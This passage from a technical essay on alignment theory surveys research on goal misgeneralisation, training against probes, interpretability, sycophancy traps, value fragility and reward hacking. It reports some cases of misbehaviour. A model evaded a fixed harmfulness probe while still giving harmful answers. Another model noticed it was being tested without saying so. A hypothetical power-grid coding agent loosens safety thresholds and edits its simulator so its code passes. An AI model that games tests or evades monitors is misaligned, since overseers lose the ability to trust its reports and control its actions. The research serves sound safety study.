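rounds. For 1,000 requirements, $\rho = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, this means training about 31,700 models. In practice far fewer might do, but nobody has shown that for large models.

The theorem covers only the requirements used in training, so developers still need to test on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for gaps, but the agent might miss the same problems as the system under test.

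### A bias that developers know about

When no available environment separates two utilities, developers could still predict which one an agent will adopt if they knew which one their training method favours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simple bias like this into the game with the dish. The agent's input recorded the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When they recorded the dish in a single layer too, even domain randomisation became fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. They could anticipate this effect because the two objects were otherwise interchangeable, which is seldom true outside a toy maze.

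Developers of language models can try to bias a model towards the intended behaviour through *alignment midtraining*, in which they train it on text about that behaviour before fine-tuning it. In an experiment reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the text presented a charter and the fine-tuning data were all ambiguous, and the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Midtraining worked less well when the text described a behaviour but neither the text nor the fine-tuning data contained an example of it. The researchers conclude that midtraining is not a comprehensive fix for gaps in later training. Text can also make behaviour worse, as Jose and Stastny's documents about acceptable cheating did once their model had learned to cheat.

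Developers can't rely on a bias unless they know how it will work in cases they haven't tried. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young had some success predicting small agents' choices from their training. They note that developers train frontier systems in several stages, and that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages affects behaviour in new environments.

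Developers could also have the agent ask for help instead of resolving the ambiguity alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking. This works only if the agent notices the relevant change. For example, an agent that has learned to ignore coins may not recognize a coin on a ledge as unfamiliar.

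### Feedback on internal states

Two networks can behave identically in training but differ internally. Adding their internal activations to a score based on behaviour makes it possible to favour one over the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a test of this idea on language models. The researchers first fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. It gives the activation $h_t$ at each word or word fragment $t$ a score $z(h_t)$, which is positive if the activation looks harmful. They then trained the model to minimise

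$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\big) + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $T$ is the number of fragments and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its original answers to ordinary instructions. A fragment with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing.

When the researchers left the probe unchanged, training soon lowered the loss by moving the model's activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the model went on giving harmful answers. When they refitted the probe after every update, harmful answers became much less common, even under attacks designed to elicit them. The same method with probes for dishonesty made another model less likely to contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In both cases, the models the researchers selected kept at least 95 per cent of their performance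 on general tests. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models, so the training hadn't destroyed the information a monitor would need.

The trained model rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The model may have learned to avoid the internal states that the probe detects rather than to avoid harm. The training was also fairly light, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a system under stronger training pressure might evade even a probe that keeps changing.

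The probe can also be ambiguous. If developers label only code that the engineer has assessed accurately, a probe for faulty code fits the labels as well as a probe for code that the engineer would call faulty. Training against the second probe would again favour the evaluation simulator. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which describes using probes to reward factually correct claims, identifies a similar problem in flexible reward models, because many of them fit the same limited data. It proposes using very simple probes on features that the network has already learned. This leaves fewer possible solutions, but developers then rely on another bias, towards simple probes, and the simplest probe that fits may not be the right one.

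Interpretability researchers can't yet read a network's utility from its activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly reason without writing out their steps, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models.

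Researchers can already recover some of what a model represents at a given moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Developers can then give less weight to good behaviour in those tests. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses activation-to-text tools in its working monitors but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

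### What developers can check before deployment

In a small enough space, developers can measure the worst case directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one layout of maze walls, put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn, and found squares where some of their trained mice failed. They couldn't repeat this for every layout, because a 13-by-13 grid allows more than $10^{50}$ of them. For most systems, developers can check only part of each condition.

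| Condition | Assumption it removes | What developers can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low worst-case regret | Training doesn't separate the utilities | Regret in the levels that their search finds | Regret in levels that the search misses |
| Success on fresh requirements | Later cases differ from any that developers can sample | Results on a random sample | Whether the requirements capture what people want |
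| A known bias | Any equally capable agent may result | Behaviour in cases left out of training | Whether the bias holds in cases of a new kind |
| Feedback on internal states | Scores depend only on behaviour | Whether behaviour improves and new probes still work | What the probe detects where nobody can supply labels |

Even a perfect search covers only the levels in the designer's space. Suppose every level has one coin, which may be anywhere, and nothing else in the game is yellow. An agent that wants to reach yellow things then has no regret in any level. If someone adds a yellow gem after deployment, the agent may go to the gem instead of the coin, and no search of the original space could have revealed this.

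## What an error in the world model costs, and what an error in the utility costs

Training rarely makes an agent's beliefs and utility match the true environment and the objective utility exactly, so the effects of small mismatches matter. In the published theorems, small errors in a causal model reduce an agent's performance only slightly, but an agent whose utility is wrong in a tiny fraction of cases may bring about the worst possible outcome. Much of this apparent contrast comes from measuring the two errors in different ways.

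### Small errors in a causal model

Richens and Everitt's first two theorems recover a causal model from an agent's choices. Their Theorem 3 goes in the other direction, from the true causal model to the best policy for any utility over its variables, under every shift the model can describe. If each conditional probability in the model is wrong by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, one can still find policies whose regret grows only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

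The probability of a complete state of the environment is a product of conditional probabilities. Small errors in these factors change the product, and so the expected utility of each decision, roughly in proportion. An agent that picks the decision with the highest estimated utility loses at most twice the largest error in its estimates, since it may overestimate the decision it picks and underestimate the best one.

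The slope depends on the environment. For $n$ variables with two values each and a utility between 0 and 1, adding up the errors gives an average regret of at most $2n\epsilon$, which is 0.04 for 20 variables and errors of 0.001. The agent that chose between two treatments has a regret of at most 0.005 if it believes that treatment A works with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8 in patients with the genetic variant. If it believes 0.7, its regret can reach 0.06.

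The average loss can be small even when the loss in rare cases is large. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for one healthy patient in 1,000. A patient who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.5. An agent that believes the false-positive rate is four in 1,000 will estimate this probability as 0.2. If treatment is worth 1 to a patient with the disease and 0 to anyone else, and waiting is worth 0.3, the agent will wrongly wait. This loses 0.2 for each patient who tests positive, but only 0.0004 on average over all patients.

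### A false belief that fits the agent's own data

Theorem 3 assumes the model is already nearly right. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can't learn an accurate model because the truth isn't among the models they can represent.

In their simplest example, which is about sycophancy, a language model can either agree with a user's mistaken opinion or honestly correct it. The model gets 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise, and it wants approval. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$. But the model assumes that these probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and it can adjust only $\theta$, so it can't represent users who usually approve of both.

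The agent chooses the $\theta$ that best fits its experience. If it agrees with users in a fraction $\pi$ of its answers, the best fit is

$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

It then prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and to be honest if $\theta^*$ is below 0.5. Its new behaviour produces new data, and it fits $\theta$ again to that data.

Suppose that users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval and sets $\theta$ to 0.6. It concludes that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing, with a regret of 0.3. If the agent is honest in 10 per cent of its answers, the best fit only falls to 0.55, and it still prefers to agree. It has to be honest in more than 20 per cent of its answers before it expects honesty to win more approval. An agent that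 starts out always honest sets $\theta$ to 0.1 and stays honest.

Xu and colleagues call a behaviour like this a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, meaning that the agent's action is its best choice under the model that best fits the data the action produces. There may be no such equilibrium when users usually disapprove of both answers, because giving either answer makes the other look better.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent with the one-number model | Agent that knows both rates |
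|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Keeps doing whichever it started with | Honest |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Alternates between the two | Honest |

The one-number agent is certain to end up honest only if $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, whereas an agent that knows both rates is honest whenever $p_H > p_S$. In the first row, the reward is at fault, because both agents correctly expect more approval for agreeing.

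This doesn't contradict Theorem 3. The agent that always agrees is wrong about honesty by 0.5, which is not a small error. But it predicts the approval of its own answers perfectly, so a test of those predictions would find no error. An agent can therefore have the right utility, learn from plenty of data and stay badly mistaken.

Xu and colleagues go too far when they call such failures "structural necessities". Their model class can't store two separate approval rates, but any large network could. A more flexible agent could still get stuck if it never tried honesty, but a small amount of honesty would be enough to correct it. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduce the regions they predict. This is evidence about the models' behaviour, though other mechanisms might produce the same regions. Xu and colleagues also propose designing agents'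 priors to exclude beliefs that justify unsafe behaviour. In this example, it would be simpler to let the agent represent the true approval rates.

### Values that agree almost everywhere

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what can go wrong when an agent's utility passes a strict test but isn't exactly right. They write $f(x)$ for the value that humans place on a state $x$ of the world, and $g(x)$ for the value that the agent places on it. An *optimiser* changes the probabilities of the states, depending on $g$ and on a number $k$ that stands for optimising power. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where $g$ is close to its maximum. For example, an optimiser might turn the starting probabilities $p(x)$ into

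$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

Cross and colleagues call $g$ *catastrophic* for $f$ if the expected value of $f$ falls to its minimum as $k$ grows, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities. $g$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic* for $f$ if the limit is at most $\eta$.

In their first setting, the world has $N$ possible states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that $f$ and $g$ differ in at most a fraction $\beta$ of states. If humans consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic $g$ can meet this condition whenever $\beta \ge 1/N$, which allows $f$ and $g$ to differ in just one state.

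Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches. Humans value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. If the collision starts with a probability of 0.001 and the other settings with 0.333 each, the expected human value under the optimiser above rises from 0.67 at $k=0$ to 0.87 at $k=10$, then falls to 0.62 at $k=50$ and 0.01 at $k=100$. Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability between the settings that the agent values correctly.

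Making the mistake rarer gives little protection against this optimiser. The collision becomes as likely as the best setting at about $k=58$. If the collision's starting probability were a billion times lower, this would happen at about $k=265$. An agent that drew settings at random would then need about a billion times as many draws to reach the collision, so the protection depends on how the agent searches.

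The result is less severe if humans consider some states perfect. As long as $f$ takes at least three values, a catastrophic $g$ must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 10 states in 100 are perfect, $g$ must be wrong about at least 11. But an agent that values a disaster as highly as a perfect state doesn't count as catastrophic under this definition, even though it might choose the disaster.

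In the second setting, the state of the world is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube and both value functions are continuous. Training guarantees that $f$ and $g$ differ by more than $\alpha$ with probability below $\beta$. However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, a catastrophic $g$ can meet this condition. The proof constructs such a $g$ by adding a thin spike to $f$ at its lowest point, so that the worst state for humans becomes the one the agent values most.

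Continuity allows a spike of any width. Limiting how fast the functions can change gives the spike a minimum width, but in many dimensions a random test may still be very unlikely to find it. If neither function can change by more than 5 per unit of distance and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the two functions differ by more than 0.1 everywhere within 0.09 of the tip of the spike. This region covers at least 9 per cent of states in a one-dimensional world, where a random test would easily find it, but may cover less than one ten-billionth of them in ten dimensions.

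The third setting is closer to how people usually think about values. Human value depends on several attributes, and the agent cares about all of them but may trade them off differently than humans do. If the range of possible attributes is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic agent of this kind exists exactly when humans give a value of $\eta$ or less to some state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely.

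The loss from an error in the utility depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose that meals $a$ and satisfaction $b$ can take any non-negative values with $a^2+b^2 \le 1$, and that people value $a+b$. An agent that gives meals 10 per cent too much weight loses about 0.1 per cent of the achievable value. Even an agent that cares almost exclusively about meals loses about 29 per cent.

Like Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1, these theorems show that a bad utility can pass, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues make this point and describe their spike as not particularly natural.

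### Measures that protect the true goal

A low rate of disagreement offers no protection because an optimiser can seek out the disagreements. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ordinary distance between two reward functions is also a poor guide. Multiplying a reward by 100 can move it far from the original without changing any decisions. The rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

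*STARC metrics* avoid both problems. They remove the differences that don't affect how an environment's policies rank, namely potential shaping, redistribution and scale, and then measure a distance. A small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, however hard the agent optimises, and a large distance means worst-case regret is high. An earlier measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives an upper bound on regret for optimal policies, but the *STARC* paper argues that, under its own definition of regret, this measure provides neither an upper nor a lower bound.

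However, STARC metrics depend on the transition probabilities of one environment. For example, the two rewards for the button that opens one of two doors have a distance of zero while both doors are equally likely, but may have different optimal actions after someone adjusts the button. A developer who wants protection under distributional shift therefore has to check the distance in each shifted environment.

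Another approach is to limit how far the agent moves away from familiar behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that a proxy reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in the states that some reference policy visits. They measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. If a new policy's average proxy reward is $m$ above the reference policy's, its gain in true reward is at least

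$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action there. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. A policy with $m=0.5$ and $\chi^2=0.3$ is guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.35. A policy with $m=2$ and $\chi^2=30$ scores four times as well on the proxy, but the guarantee falls to −0.42, so it may be worse than the reference policy. If a policy enters states that the reference policy never visits, there is no guarantee.

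*Correlated Proxies* (2024), which introduced this definition of a correlated proxy, reports that penalizing $\chi^2$ led to better performance under the true reward in every environment tested. The results on Goodhart's law that Maier and colleagues cite suggest that, without such a penalty, the outcome depends on how common extreme proxy errors are compared with extreme true values.

### Confusing reward with long-run value

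People often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which even a small reward for progress leads to the worst possible behaviour.

The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and then returns it to the common state. Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that always moves on averages

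$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} = \frac{0.99}{1.02} \approx 0.97$$

per step. One that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, which is the lowest possible.

Now suppose the developers' reward function gives 1 instead of −1 for the intermediate state and is otherwise correct. Staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on earns an average of $(0.01 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100)/1.02 \approx 0.99$ per step, because reaching the goal sends the agent back for another long wait. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever.

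Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing the true reward $r$ with the long-run value $V_*$, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. Up to scale and a constant, the mistaken reward is

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, since the goal is one step away. If we set the common state's value to 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. The agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02. For any fixed $\beta$, however small, the agent still gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

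Standard methods of learning rewards from human choices can easily produce this mistake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. If people compare single steps by where they lead, but the learning method assumes that they compare only immediate rewards, the method learns $V_*$ as the reward. In earlier experiments on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key.

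Potential shaping avoids the trap because the agent gets no extra reward for waiting in a valuable state. The trap also requires a goal that the agent can't revisit often and an intermediate state where it can stay indefinitely.

The error is larger than it looks. The reward for the intermediate state is wrong by 2, which is small compared with the largest reward, 100. But the agent can collect the 100 only about once in 100 steps, and the best and worst policies differ by just 1.97 per step. An error of 2 per step lowers the agent's average reward by the full 1.97. To judge whether an error is small, developers should compare it with the differences between policies' average rewards, rather than with the largest reward.

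### More capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how the danger changes with capability when rewards depend only on outcomes. It compares two baselines. An untrained robot, which acts without knowing anything about its environment or its designers' wishes, will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the paper's model, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe, so an incompetent one is useless but safe.

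Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but a capable agent would have many others.

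Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about the true reward $r^*$ a proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain for a fully capable agent to be safe. Let $v$ be the lowest acceptable expected value, and let $u$ be slightly more than the expected value of optimising the best reward chosen without any information. (They add half a standard deviation.) Let $q$ be the largest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Then

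$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right].$$

If $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.001 and $q$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The factor $1/q$ appears because many good outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the reward must also identify good alternatives.

Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the conclusion that nobody could specify a safe reward depends on far larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues argue that such numbers are realistic. They suggest that describing a single outcome, such as the complete future record of a software system, could take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

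The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. Now $q$ is the probability of reaching a group. If an agent could reach some group half the time, the bound in the example would fall from 4 million bits to about 8. Marklund and colleagues argue that the groups may be as hard to reach as single outcomes. That seems too pessimistic for a category as broad as "the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the tests", though developers would still have to specify the category correctly.

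They also prove that a flawed reward can be useful when capability is limited. Given any information about the true reward, however little, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure that does better than acting without information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It requires that the uninformed policies that look best in advance sometimes differ in how well they turn out, and it doesn't specify which proxy to use or when to stop optimising.

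Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. In the railway example, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 per cent causes a collision 1 per cent of the time and has an expected value of 0.89. But it would be unlikely to find a cure that only one option in a million could produce.

### One measure for both errors

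As with the agents that count their wealth in dollars and in yen, we can usually redescribe an error in beliefs as an error in utility without changing any of the agent's choices. So if one kind of error looks much more dangerous than the other, we should check whether we have measured both the same way.

Theorem 3 limits the largest error in any probability. The corresponding assumption about utility is that $\tilde{U}$ differs from $U$ by at most $\epsilon$ in every outcome. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for $\tilde{U}$ and $\pi^*$ is the best for $U$, then

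$$\mathbb{E}^{\tilde\pi}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\tilde\pi}[\tilde{U}] - \epsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[\tilde{U}] - \epsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - 2\epsilon.$$

The regret is at most $2\epsilon$ under every shift, even with unlimited optimising power. By this measure, utility isn't fragile at all.

The fragility theorems instead limit how often the utility is wrong, and beliefs are just as fragile by that measure. A railway agent with the right values might compare a million plans and correctly predict the results of all but one, which it expects to go perfectly but which would cause a collision. The agent would choose that plan.

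| What is small | Wrong beliefs, right utility | Right beliefs, wrong utility |
|---|---|---|
| The largest error anywhere | Regret grows in proportion to the error | Regret is at most twice the error |
| The share of cases with an error | The agent may choose the one plan it badly overestimates | The agent may choose the one state it badly overvalues |
| The error on familiar behaviour | The sycophantic agent predicts its own approval perfectly but is wrong about honesty | The true reward may be very low in states that the reference policy never visits |

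Unlimited optimisation matters in the second row because a weaker agent might never find the rare mistake. Independence matters because it prevents developers from ruling out many bad outcomes at once. The guarantee for beliefs also holds only if the stakes are limited. If an accident would lower utility by 1,000 and the agent assigns it a probability of 0 instead of 0.001, its estimate of expected utility is wrong by 1.

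An error in the utility does little harm if, in every outcome the agent could bring about, the error is small compared with the differences in utility between the agent's policies. It may also do little harm if the agent stays close to behaviour that developers have checked, or can't search well enough to find the rare outcomes that it overvalues.

There are still two reasons to worry more about utility in practice. First, competence across a wide range of shifts limits the errors in an agent's world model but does not similarly limit the errors in its utility.

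Second, mistaken beliefs often lead to surprises. If the railway agent with the right values survives its collision, the surprise gives it a reason to change its plans. The agent that values collisions gets what it expected, so it has no such reason. The sycophantic agent is a partial exception, because its false belief about honesty perfectly predicts the results of its usual behaviour.
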